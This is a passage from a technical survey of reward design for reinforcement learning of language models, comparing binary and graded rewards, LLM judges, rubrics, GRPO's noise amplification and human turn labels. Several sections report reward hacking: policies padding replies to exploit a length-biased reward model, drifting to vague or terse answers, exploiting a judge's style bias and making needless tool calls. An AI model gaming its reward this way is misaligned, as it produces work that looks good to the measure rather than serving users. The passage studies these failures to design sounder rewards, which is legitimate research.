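*Echo-N1* includes a comparison on an open-ended task. For each training conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies and graded them from 1 to 5, and a reply graded 3 became the reference. The policy, based on the open model Qwen3-32B, got a reward of 1 if a judge trained for the purpose preferred its reply to the reference, and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on whether one reply is better than another, because the task has no correct reply to check against. The policy has a realistic chance of winning because the reference is only middling.

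Zhang, Sun and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model, WorldPM-72B, on the same preference data. On held-out pairs, it picked the preferred reply 98.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for their judge, although the judge had to be right with the two replies in either order. But WorldPM failed quickly as a training reward. The policy's replies grew longer within a few steps until they reached the maximum length. The preferred replies in the training data were usually longer, and WorldPM had apparently learned to reward length itself.

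The team then varied how it converted WorldPM's output into a reward. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples with the raw score, and after about 4,000 with the estimated probability that the policy's reply would beat a reference.

In a separate test, the team compared using this probability directly as a continuous reward with using a discrete reward that recorded only a win or a loss. The discrete reward performed better, and reward hacking began later with it. The team shows this result in training curves but doesn't state how long the delay was.

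One likely reason is that a continuous reward increases even with small gains. If padding a reply raises its estimated chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.99, the continuous reward goes up, but the binary reward stays at 1. Padding still raises the binary reward when it turns a narrow loss into a win, which may be why the binary reward delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

The test used one reward model with a strong bias towards length, so it doesn't show that binary rewards would beat a more reliable graded score. A language model judged the finished chatbot, trained with the binary reward, better than the original Qwen3-32B in 79.9% of comparisons and better than Kimi-K2, a stronger open model, in 38.0%. These results show that a binary reward can improve empathetic conversation. They don't show that it works better than a graded one, because the chatbot wasn't compared with a version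 trained on continuous rewards.

### All-or-nothing rewards for factual accuracy

Some properties of a long answer are closer to pass or fail than its overall quality is. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to make fewer false statements, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each response, their system retrieved passages from web pages collected beforehand, and a second language model looked for contradictions between the response and the passages. The response got 0 if the second model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

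They compared this binary retrieval-augmented reward with two graded ones. One, VeriScore, splits a response into separate claims and rewards the share that the documents support. The other is a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval is a test of general chat quality, also scored by a language model.

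| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On long answers, the binary reward reduced errors only slightly more than VeriScore did. The larger difference was in chat quality, which fell by 12.5 points with VeriScore and barely changed with the binary reward.

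A model can easily raise its share of correct claims without correcting any errors. Suppose a response makes six true claims and four false ones, for a score of 0.6. Adding ten trivially true statements raises the score to 0.8 and leaves all four errors in place, while the binary reward stays at 0. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model drifted towards vague, general statements.

The binary reward also gives a biography with one wrong date the same score as one that is invented throughout. It can still teach accuracy because the model can easily avoid a 0, for example by leaving out doubtful claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, saying "I don't know" also earned a 1. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the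 time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

A policy can exploit this reward too, by saying very little. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, training produced short, uninformative answers that had few errors because they made few claims. Tripling the penalty prevented this, so the binary reward depended on the penalty to keep answers useful.

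Two further tests help show which part of the design mattered. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 did not remove its sensitivity to style, and chat quality still fell. In the other test, the same model that had looked for contradictions instead rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to exploit its bias toward certain styles. Neither rounding off a faulty score nor using a better check with a finer scale was enough. The reward that worked was based on one fairly clear question about the whole response.

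Even then, the gain was in accuracy, which the reward measured. AlpacaEval scores stayed about level, so the answers did not become noticeably better in general.

### Turning open-ended tasks into choices

Another approach gives the model a related task that has an answer key, instead of scoring its open-ended responses. Zhang, Ding and colleagues took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with one preferred and one rejected response. They showed the model both responses in random order and asked which was better. The reward was 1 if the model picked the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

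This trains the model to judge writing in the hope that it will also write better. The model reasons before it chooses, so it practises working out what a user wants and where a response fails. But training on choices alone made its responses very short. To counter this, the researchers added ordinary training with a reward model on a small set of open-ended prompts, with a weight of 0.1, so the method they finally tested includes a graded reward.

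They compared it with training on a reward model alone, using the same number of samples and the same computing budget. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks for chat, creative writing and following instructions.

| Model | Untrained | Reward model alone | Choices plus reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
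| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two models had already learned to reason at length before answering, and they gained an average of 3.29 and 2.30 points over the reward model alone. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not, gained only 0.50 and improved on four of the seven benchmarks. These averages combine benchmarks that use different scales. The first model's AlpacaEval score rose by more than 10 points, which accounts for nearly half of its total gain.

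The extra preference data alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When the researchers trained the first model directly to favour the preferred responses in the same pairs, it averaged only 33.77. But that method learns from text that other models or people wrote, so the two methods differ in more than the form of the reward.

The answer key in this approach records somebody's preference. That makes the reward easy to compute, but the preference may not be right, and different users still want different things. The binary reward also applies only to the model's choice, so judging a reply the model writes itself requires another kind of score.

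### Partial credit against exact match

A more direct comparison changes only the scale of the reward. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool and a Python interpreter. Their usual reward was exact match, the binary check against a reference answer. In one experiment they replaced it with token-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

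F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of words in the reference that appear in the answer. If the reference is "14 March 1879" and the model answers "March 1879", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match gives 0.

The researchers ran the whole training process with an F1 reward and again with an exact-match reward, then tested both models by exact match on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The average score was 48.2 with the F1 reward and 48.0 with the exact-match reward, so the choice of reward made almost no difference overall.

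The near-tie combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. F1 raised scores on factual questions that require several searches, from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on the harder MuSiQue, but lowered them on grade-school maths and on questions about financial tables. A numerical answer can share most of its words with the reference and still be wrong. For example, "4.3 million" has an F1 of 0.5 against a reference of "4.2 million", although sharing the word "million" doesn't make the answer more useful.

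Question answering with reference answers is a weak test of grading for open-ended work, so the averages are weak evidence that grading adds little there. Every question had a known answer, and F1 measured how closely the model's wording matched it. Advice has no such reference, and grading it is meant to distinguish better from worse among many acceptable replies. The test also used exact match, which favored the binary reward because it trained the model on that same measure. Kumar and colleagues say that the experiment does not cover open-ended tasks without references, which would need another source of reward.

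### Where a binary reward is enough

A binary reward works best when the property it checks is pass or fail and the model already succeeds some of the time. Verma gives these two conditions, under which the responses in a group get different scores without partial credit. Whether a reply contradicts a reliable document and whether the email in the job conversation states the agreed start date both come close to meeting the first condition. Whether the model gave good advice is a matter of degree, which a pass mark would hide.

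A model needs to succeed sometimes to learn from pass-or-fail rewards. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learns to mark points and draw lines on images. When it got credit only for marks that landed close to the target, it almost never found a useful action and used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per sample. When the reward rose steadily as a mark came closer, it used the tool 0.643 times per sample. A program can measure the distance from the target exactly, so partial credit added information and very little noise here. Such distances are rarely available on open-ended tasks, but developers can make passing easier instead, as the *Echo-N1* team did by choosing a middling reference reply.

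The remaining reason to prefer a binary reward is that the graded score may be too noisy or too easy to exploit. Verma trained a search agent on F1 alone, and its finer scale supplied the signal that a binary reward lacks. But the agent began to make needless tool calls and its training collapsed, because F1 rewarded overlapping words regardless of whether the agent had found evidence or wasted searches.

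Developers can check for this before training. Verma recommends testing a reward on hand-written good, bad and near-miss replies. For open-ended work, it would make sense to include several equally good replies that differ in length and style. If their scores differ as much as those of good and bad replies, the finer scale is mostly noise, and a pass mark or a few broad levels will be safer. If equally good replies score about the same and better ones score reliably higher, a pass mark would throw away differences the model could learn from.

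## Scoring responses on a graded scale with judges and rubrics

A finer scale can add information or only noise, depending on how the score is produced. For open-ended tasks, the score often comes from a judge. A developer can ask the judge for an overall rating, a rating against a reference answer, or a series of checks against a rubric (a list of criteria, often written for one prompt).

### Ratings from 1 to 10

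*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest method as a baseline. The judge reads the user's prompt and the response, then rates the overall quality as a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. The instructions don't explain what separates a 7 from an 8, so the judge has to supply its own standard.

That standard tends to be lenient and inconsistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had them rate every response ten times. The most consistent judges gave a response their most common score for it 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. Preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, but two of the strongest judges gave even the rejected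 responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the high scores to the lack of a comparison, since most responses look good when read alone.

When nearly all scores fall between 7 and 9, many tie. The table shows how two of the judges scored the pairs, with GPT-4's preference as the standard.

| Judge and scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
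|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale produced fewer ties with both judges, but it helped only Llama, because a finer scale is useful only when the judge can make finer distinctions. With Llama, the share of ties fell by 15 percentage points, of which 11 went to the right order and 4 to the wrong one. With InternLM, it fell by 35 percentage points, split almost evenly between right and wrong.

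### A finer value from the judge's probabilities

A judge that answers "8" has usually given some probability to 7 and 9 as well. Instead of taking the single number it writes, a program can read off the probability of each possible score and average the scores with those weights:

score = Σ k × P(k)

Suppose a judge gives two responses each a 60% chance of an 8, but gives the first a 40% chance of a 9 and the second a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the weighted averages are 8.4 and 7.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that taking the most likely score discards information that the weighted average keeps. The weighted average is also the same on every run, because nothing is sampled.

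In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, using weighted scores to pick the better of two responses was at least as accurate as using ordinary 1–10 ratings, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. Weighted scores were not clearly closer to ratings by people or by GPT-4, and with strong judges, both kinds of score correlated with those ratings at around 0.6.

The method also requires access to the judge's probabilities, and in these tests the judge had to give its number without reasoning first. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, failed entirely because it didn't follow the changed prompt. Asking "is this response good?" and using the probability of "yes" gave values mostly close to 0 or 1, so the reward was nearly binary.

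### When the scale or the judge changes

A score also depends on the range of numbers the judge can choose from. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale of 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Differences of more than 10 points were more common on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing (19.9%), than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

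Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of this, but the averages also changed. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the mean was 97.4 with the 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 with the 0-to-10 scale. Unusual ranges had much larger effects. With a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores changed by more than 10 points.

Judges also differ in severity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares several judges with human raters on essays. For one judge, 91.3% of errors were scores below the human label.

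A judge's severity alone does no harm in GRPO if the same judge scores the whole group, because subtracting the group's mean removes any offset the scores share. But if a group has two equally good responses, and a lenient judge gives one an 8 while a strict judge gives the other a 6, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the update reinforces the one the lenient judge scored. Replacing the judge partway through a run is less harmful, but the average reward may jump even though the policy hasn't changed, so the training curve no longer shows whether the model is improving.

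### From a reference answer to a rubric

A judge can score a response by comparing it with a good reference answer. In the version Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge sees both and rates the response from 1 to 10. The reference helps most when it contains facts the judge might not know. It works less well for advice, because a good response may lose marks for taking a different approach.

A rubric instead states what a good response needs. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric uses one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes/no question. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), yes/no checklists are easy to add up but coarse,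 while criteria with several described levels fall between a checklist and a free-text critique.

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses yes/no checks. Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each one, guided by a reference answer. The models were told to write 7 to 20 items per prompt, and the average was 7.5. Each item had to make sense alone, so that a judge could check it without outside knowledge, and was classed as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

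One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. Of the rubric's seven items, the two essential ones require the formula and the lower starting dose, and one of the important ones requires the reason for correcting only partly. Checking only the final number would ignore the reasoning, and a direct rating would depend on whether the judge already knew about the danger.

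### Turning the checks into one number

With explicit aggregation, the judge checks each item separately and a formula combines the results:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

c_j is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the item's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many items the rubric has. If the only item checks for the known answer, the formula reduces to the binary reward used in maths.

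Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

In the third turn of the job conversation, the user mentions that their father has been ill since spring. Suppose the model replies with only a short expression of sympathy, and the rubric has four items.

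| Criterion | Category | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the father's illness | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Asks about something the decision depends on | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Is no longer than a short paragraph | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids telling the user what to decide | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. A rule that required passing every item would have given 0. With these weights, four yes/no checks can produce 14 different rewards, and the individual checks show which item the response failed.

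The formula also lets a response make up for failing any item by satisfying others. A response that ignored the father's illness but satisfied the other three items would get 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66, even though the first item is supposed to be essential. If failing one item should fail the whole response, the formula needs an extra rule.

With implicit aggregation, the judge gets the whole rubric, including the categories, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose weights, and the judge can treat a missing essential item as fatal. But each response again gets only a single rating, so ratings may cluster and tie, and the judge leaves no record of how it weighed the items. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with implicit aggregation and found fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret.

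### The comparison on HealthBench

To compare these methods, Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. They tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. The rubric rewards in this comparison used implicit aggregation.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
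|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Rubrics written without reference answers raised the score by 8.1 points over direct ratings. The judge received no expert knowledge in that comparison, so the gain came from having another model specify in advance what to look for. Writing the rubrics with reference answers added another 3.9 points. Human-written rubrics, which are expensive to produce, did no better than synthetic ones written with references. The 1.1-point difference is probably too small to mean much, since an apparently similar set-up with synthetic rubrics scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments.

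However, HealthBench itself grades responses with rubrics, which physicians wrote for each conversation, so a model trained with rubrics may do well partly because the test uses them too. GPQA-Diamond is a fairer check because it consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, which are scored without rubrics. Training with rubrics beat training with direct ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

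Further experiments suggest that specific criteria matter more than exact weights. Applying the same four general criteria to every prompt, such as "the response is concise", worked worse than writing a rubric for each prompt. The score was 34.9% with only the essential rubric items and 37.2% with full rubrics. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric cannot easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

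A rubric can still miss how the parts of a response work together, so a speech may satisfy every item and be dull. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines three scores. The first comes from a rubric whose items are marked "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The second is an overall rating from 0 to 10, and the third comes from programs that check exact requirements such as length. On RewardBench v2, a test of how well judges rank responses, the combination raised one judge's score from 66.3 to 78.1 and a stronger judge's from 80.0 to 85.1. The test's "Ties" category covers questions with several equally good answers, like the one about Wimbledon. There, the two judges' scores rose from 71.5 to 89.1 and from 88.6 to 97.3.

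### Scoring each turn as it happens

A judge can score a single turn of a conversation if it reads the history so far and the new response. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for emotional support. At each turn, the model analyses the conversation so far, infers the user's emotional state and chooses a strategy, writing out each step before it writes the reply. Some conversations include a picture of the user's face, which the model can use to infer their emotional state.

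A separate model called UnifiReward judges these parts in order. It is a reward model trained on human labels, but it works like a judge, writing verdicts that a program converts into points:

- 0.5 points for each reasoning step it marks as correct
- 0.5 points if the reply is as good as a reference reply or better
- 1 point if the output contains all the required parts

A turn with two correct steps and a reply worse than the reference therefore gets 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 points out of 3. The reply is all the user sees, but it counts for no more than one reasoning step. One model judges both the steps and the reply because separate judges could contradict each other. For example, one judge might approve reasoning that calls for comfort while the other gives its top score to a reply full of practical advice.

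GRPO samples four responses to the same history and compares their points. Because each response gets its reward immediately, the four conversations don't need to continue to the end, which avoids the rapid growth in the number of alternatives that *MICA* describes.

The scores depend on how accurate the verdicts are. On held-out examples, UnifiReward detected 67% of the faulty analyses of the conversation, 30% of the faulty inferences about emotion and 43% of the faulty choices of strategy. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same, detected between 4% and 11%, so training the judge helped a lot. But the policy still gets the half point about 70% of the time when it misreads the user's emotions.

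Wang and colleagues tested the trained models in conversations of up to 20 rounds with a simulated user. After each round, a language model scored the user's emotional state.

| Model | Final emotional score | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the original model | 72.5 | 16.5% |
| After training on example conversations | 26.0 | 47.5% |
| After further training with UnifiReward | 73.5 | 13.5% |
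| The same, with a penalty for repetition | 85.1 | 4.5% |

Training with UnifiReward raised the score by 47.5 points, but almost all of that recovered what the previous stage had lost. With the per-turn reward alone, the model scored one point higher than the original model. Most of the final improvement came with the penalty, which lowers the reward for responses that resemble one another or repeat the earlier conversation. The table is good evidence that such rewards can drive learning, but weaker evidence that they produce a better supporter than the original model.

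*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also scores turns with a rubric, in this case to train a model that plays the user in practice conversations. The rubric covers whether each turn fits the character, whether the reasoning is sound, whether the reply follows from that reasoning, and whether the simulated user resists manipulation. The GRPO reward combines the average score over these criteria with a format check.

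### What a judge cannot know at the time

A judge that scores a turn immediately has no information about later turns. In the fourth turn of the job conversation, the model suggests asking the employer for a later start. The judge can recognize that the suggestion is sensible, but can't foresee that the employer will agree. The model's question about who would look after the father will lead the user to mention a brother they barely speak to, but the judge has to score the question before that answer. If the model invents a law in the tenant's conversation, a judge without knowledge of the relevant law may reward the answer because it looks confident and useful, even though the tenant will question it one turn later.

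This is partly an advantage, because a score given at the time doesn't penalise the model for bad luck. If the employer had refused, the suggestion would still have been good advice. But some qualities of a turn are visible only in its effects. For example, a blunt question that looks cold may lead the user to say what is really bothering them. A judge scoring at the time has to predict such effects from how the response reads, so a policy trained on its scores learns to write responses that look promising, which may include warm replies that make no progress. Scoring after the conversation has ended avoids this guesswork, but requires separating the effect of one turn from the effects of all the others.

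### How GRPO magnifies a judge's noise

Graded scores can provide a training signal when a binary reward gives every attempt in a group the same score. *ARBOR* (2026) adds rubric scores to the reward used to train search agents, and the combined reward varied within 32–42% of the groups where the original reward did not. But this variation is useful only if it reflects real differences between the responses.

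GRPO can't distinguish a judge's error from a real difference in quality. As with the four replies that scored between 0.79 and 0.81, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn small errors into full-sized advantages. Suppose eight responses are equally good and satisfy all four items in the rubric above, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on the 0.7 item. Seven rewards are 1 and one is 0.76. The misjudged response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, the same as if it had scored 0. Graded scoring is meant to give small faults small penalties, but the division undoes this whenever the other rewards in the group are equal.

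*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by splitting each reward into real quality and noise:

r_i = f_i + ε_i

If the real quality f varies within the group with variance V and the noise has variance τ², the rewards have a variance of about V + τ², and only the fraction V / (V + τ²) of that variance comes from real differences in quality. The table assumes that the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The last column gives the chance that a response whose quality is one standard deviation above average gets a positive advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this chance as a measure of reliability. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the noise in the group's mean.

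| Real spread in quality (standard deviation) | Share of variance that is real | Typical advantage without division | Typical advantage with division | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94% | 0.21 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.07 | 1 | 84% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0.05 | 1 | 66% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.05 | 1 | – |

A group of equally good responses moves the model in a random direction, and the division makes that move as large as one from a group with large differences. Without the division, it would be only about a quarter as large. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The problem is likely to get worse as training succeeds, because the responses to a prompt become more alike while the judge stays just as noisy.

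Binary rewards largely avoid this problem because their spread can't be small unless it is zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that in a group of eight with both passes and failures, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the size of the update by a factor of at most 1.51. The paper trains a model to recommend items and considers a reward equal to the share of people who named an item. If only one of 40 people named it, the division can magnify that single vote 40 times, which the paper describes as a worst case. One of its runs with the graded reward broke down, but another that controlled output length trained normally.

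The protection holds only if the pass-or-fail check is consistent. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses, it will give the same verdict to all eight responses in a group of good ones only 66% of the time. In the other groups, its mistakes produce full-sized advantages.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps when rewards are noisy. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, a model trained on graded scores from a reward model had a win rate of 48.7% with the division and 52.6% without it on AlpacaEval, which tests general chat quality. On creative writing prompts, removing the division raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%. It had little effect on maths problems with binary rewards. Weng and colleagues also switched the division off when training with their combined reward. But dividing within each group improved the results of a 2-billion-parameter model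 in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*.

Another approach is to find out which scores are noisy. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, have the judge check every rubric item five times for each response. Let q be the chance that the judge passes a particular response on an item. The variance of its verdicts across a group then has two parts:

variance of verdicts = variance of q between responses + average of q(1 − q)

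The first part is a stable difference between responses, and the second is inconsistency in the judge's verdicts on the same response. Separating them takes repeated verdicts on each response. If q is 0.5 for every response, the verdicts are random, but with only one verdict per response they will seem to distinguish the responses in almost every group. *RAR^2* keeps an item in the reward only if it is sufficiently probable that real differences account for at least half of the variance left after averaging the five verdicts.

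During training on HealthBench prompts, more than 40% of the rubric signals were unstable. Dropping the unreliable ones raised the HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 69.7% to 74.3% for one with 30 billion. The comparison models also learned from averages of repeated verdicts, so the gain came from dropping signals. Using seven verdicts instead of five required 40% more judge calls and changed the results by about half a point at most.

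Scoring a response repeatedly only reveals errors that vary between runs. A judge that always prefers longer answers, or gives credit for claims without evidence, will do so all five times, and the item will count as reliable. Making a judge more consistent can also make its verdicts worse. When Yin and colleagues had their judge always choose its most probable next token, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with human experts fell by more than 15% compared with letting it reason at length.

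## Labels from people: ratings of single turns and users' reactions

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with people's, and many reward models learn from people's labels. How useful these labels are depends on which question the annotators (the people who label the data) answer and how much they agree. Users also react to replies as they chat, for example by rephrasing a request, leaving, or pressing a thumbs-up button, and developers can collect far more of these reactions than annotators' labels.

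### Step labels in mathematics

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared reward models trained on labels for whole maths solutions with ones trained on labels for each step. They collected the step labels in PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 model-written solutions. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer to each problem, and for about 95% of the data they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

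The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. When used to choose among many attempts at each of 500 competition problems, it chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people, step labels gave better results than whole-solution labels at every amount of data tested. The researchers did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

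Later projects often label steps automatically and use people only to check a sample. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents before answering, researchers checked 50 trajectories and agreed with a language model's step labels 84% of the time.

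The question "Is this step correct?" has no direct counterpart in conversation. A labeller can check whether a maths step follows from the earlier ones, and knows what answer the solution should reach. Asking who would look after the father is neither correct nor incorrect, and nobody knows in advance which decision the question should lead to. The same difficulty arises with software agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and that researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

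Stopping at the first error also makes less sense, because a conversation can recover from a bad turn. A labeller who stopped at the generic list in turn two of the job conversation would never reach the question about the father.

### What to ask about a turn

Annotators of conversations therefore answer other questions. The table shows how they might label the generic list of pros and cons that the model wrote just after the user said the move felt wrong.

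| Question | Possible label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this reply, from 1 to 5? | 2 | What is wrong with it |
| Which of two replies is better here? | The other one, which asks why the move feels wrong | How much better it is, and whether either is good |
| Does the reply have this particular fault? | Yes, it ignores what the user just said | How much the fault matters |
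| How satisfied is the user so far, from 1 to 5? | 3, down from 4 | How good this reply is by itself |

People judge which of two things is better more reliably than they rate one thing on a scale. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had people make such comparisons during a live conversation. After each message they sent, people saw a reply from each of two models, chose the better one and gave a reason. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. Because both replies answered the same history, the comparison was fairer than GRPO's comparison of whole conversations. However, this method doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after the rejected reply.

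This method worked well when the two models clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the conversation. Comparing whole conversations worked better for differences that show only over several turns, such as a tendency towards long replies. Smith and colleagues found that no method was best in every case.

Marking particular behaviours gives more specific information than an overall rating. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations with four chatbots, and annotators marked whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user, contradicting an earlier statement or responding well to an emotion. Annotators agreed more on most of these behaviours than on 1-to-5 ratings or comparisons of conversations. The marks were also generally better at predicting how users rated their own conversations. Misread emotions, irrelevant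 replies and violations of common sense were among the best predictors, while the amount of knowledge a chatbot showed was a poor one.

To turn a set of marks into a reward, someone has to decide how much each behaviour counts. A policy that loses points only for faults may learn to say very little, as some of the models trained for factual accuracy did.

Annotators took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation to mark the behaviours that Finch and colleagues recommended, compared with 19.9 minutes to rate every reply on several scales. Each conversation had about 15 chatbot replies, so marking the behaviours took roughly a minute per reply. At this pace, labelling every response in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take nearly 90,000 hours.

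### A running score of the conversation

A running satisfaction score, often called interaction quality, rates the conversation up to the current turn. These scores usually come from a set of 200 phone calls, totaling 4,885 turns, to an automated bus-information service. Three experts rated the quality after each turn from 1 to 5, and the median rating became the label.

Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, trained a small neural network to predict these labels and used it as a reward for reinforcement learning. The formula was

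R = 5 × (final score − 1) − T

where T is the number of turns. A call of six turns that ends with a score of 4 earns 15 − 6 = 9. Only the last score enters the formula, so this was still an outcome reward, even though experts had labelled every turn.

The network gave the exact label 54% of the time, averaged over the five levels, and was within one point 94% of the time. An earlier evaluation had put the exact figure at 75%, but it included parts of the same call in both the training and test data. Because a running score carries over from turn to turn, the network could partly memorise the answer. In simulated conversations, policies trained on the estimated score completed about as many tasks as policies rewarded for task success, and had higher estimated satisfaction. But estimators of this kind also produced the satisfaction figure, so it is weak evidence that real users would be happier.

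A running score may also be harder to give than a rating of one reply. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, tested both with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Eight users pursued 30 set goals. They rated each response for half of the goals and the interaction so far for the other half. Annotators then answered the same question about the same turns.

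| Question | Correlation between annotators | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| How good was this response? | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| How good is the interaction so far? | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Seeing the whole conversation also helped the annotators who rated single responses, because they could use the user's next message, such as a repeated request. And it is usually clear whether Alexa did what the user asked, such as cancelling an appointment. Annotators are unlikely to agree so closely about the quality of advice.

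### How far raters agree

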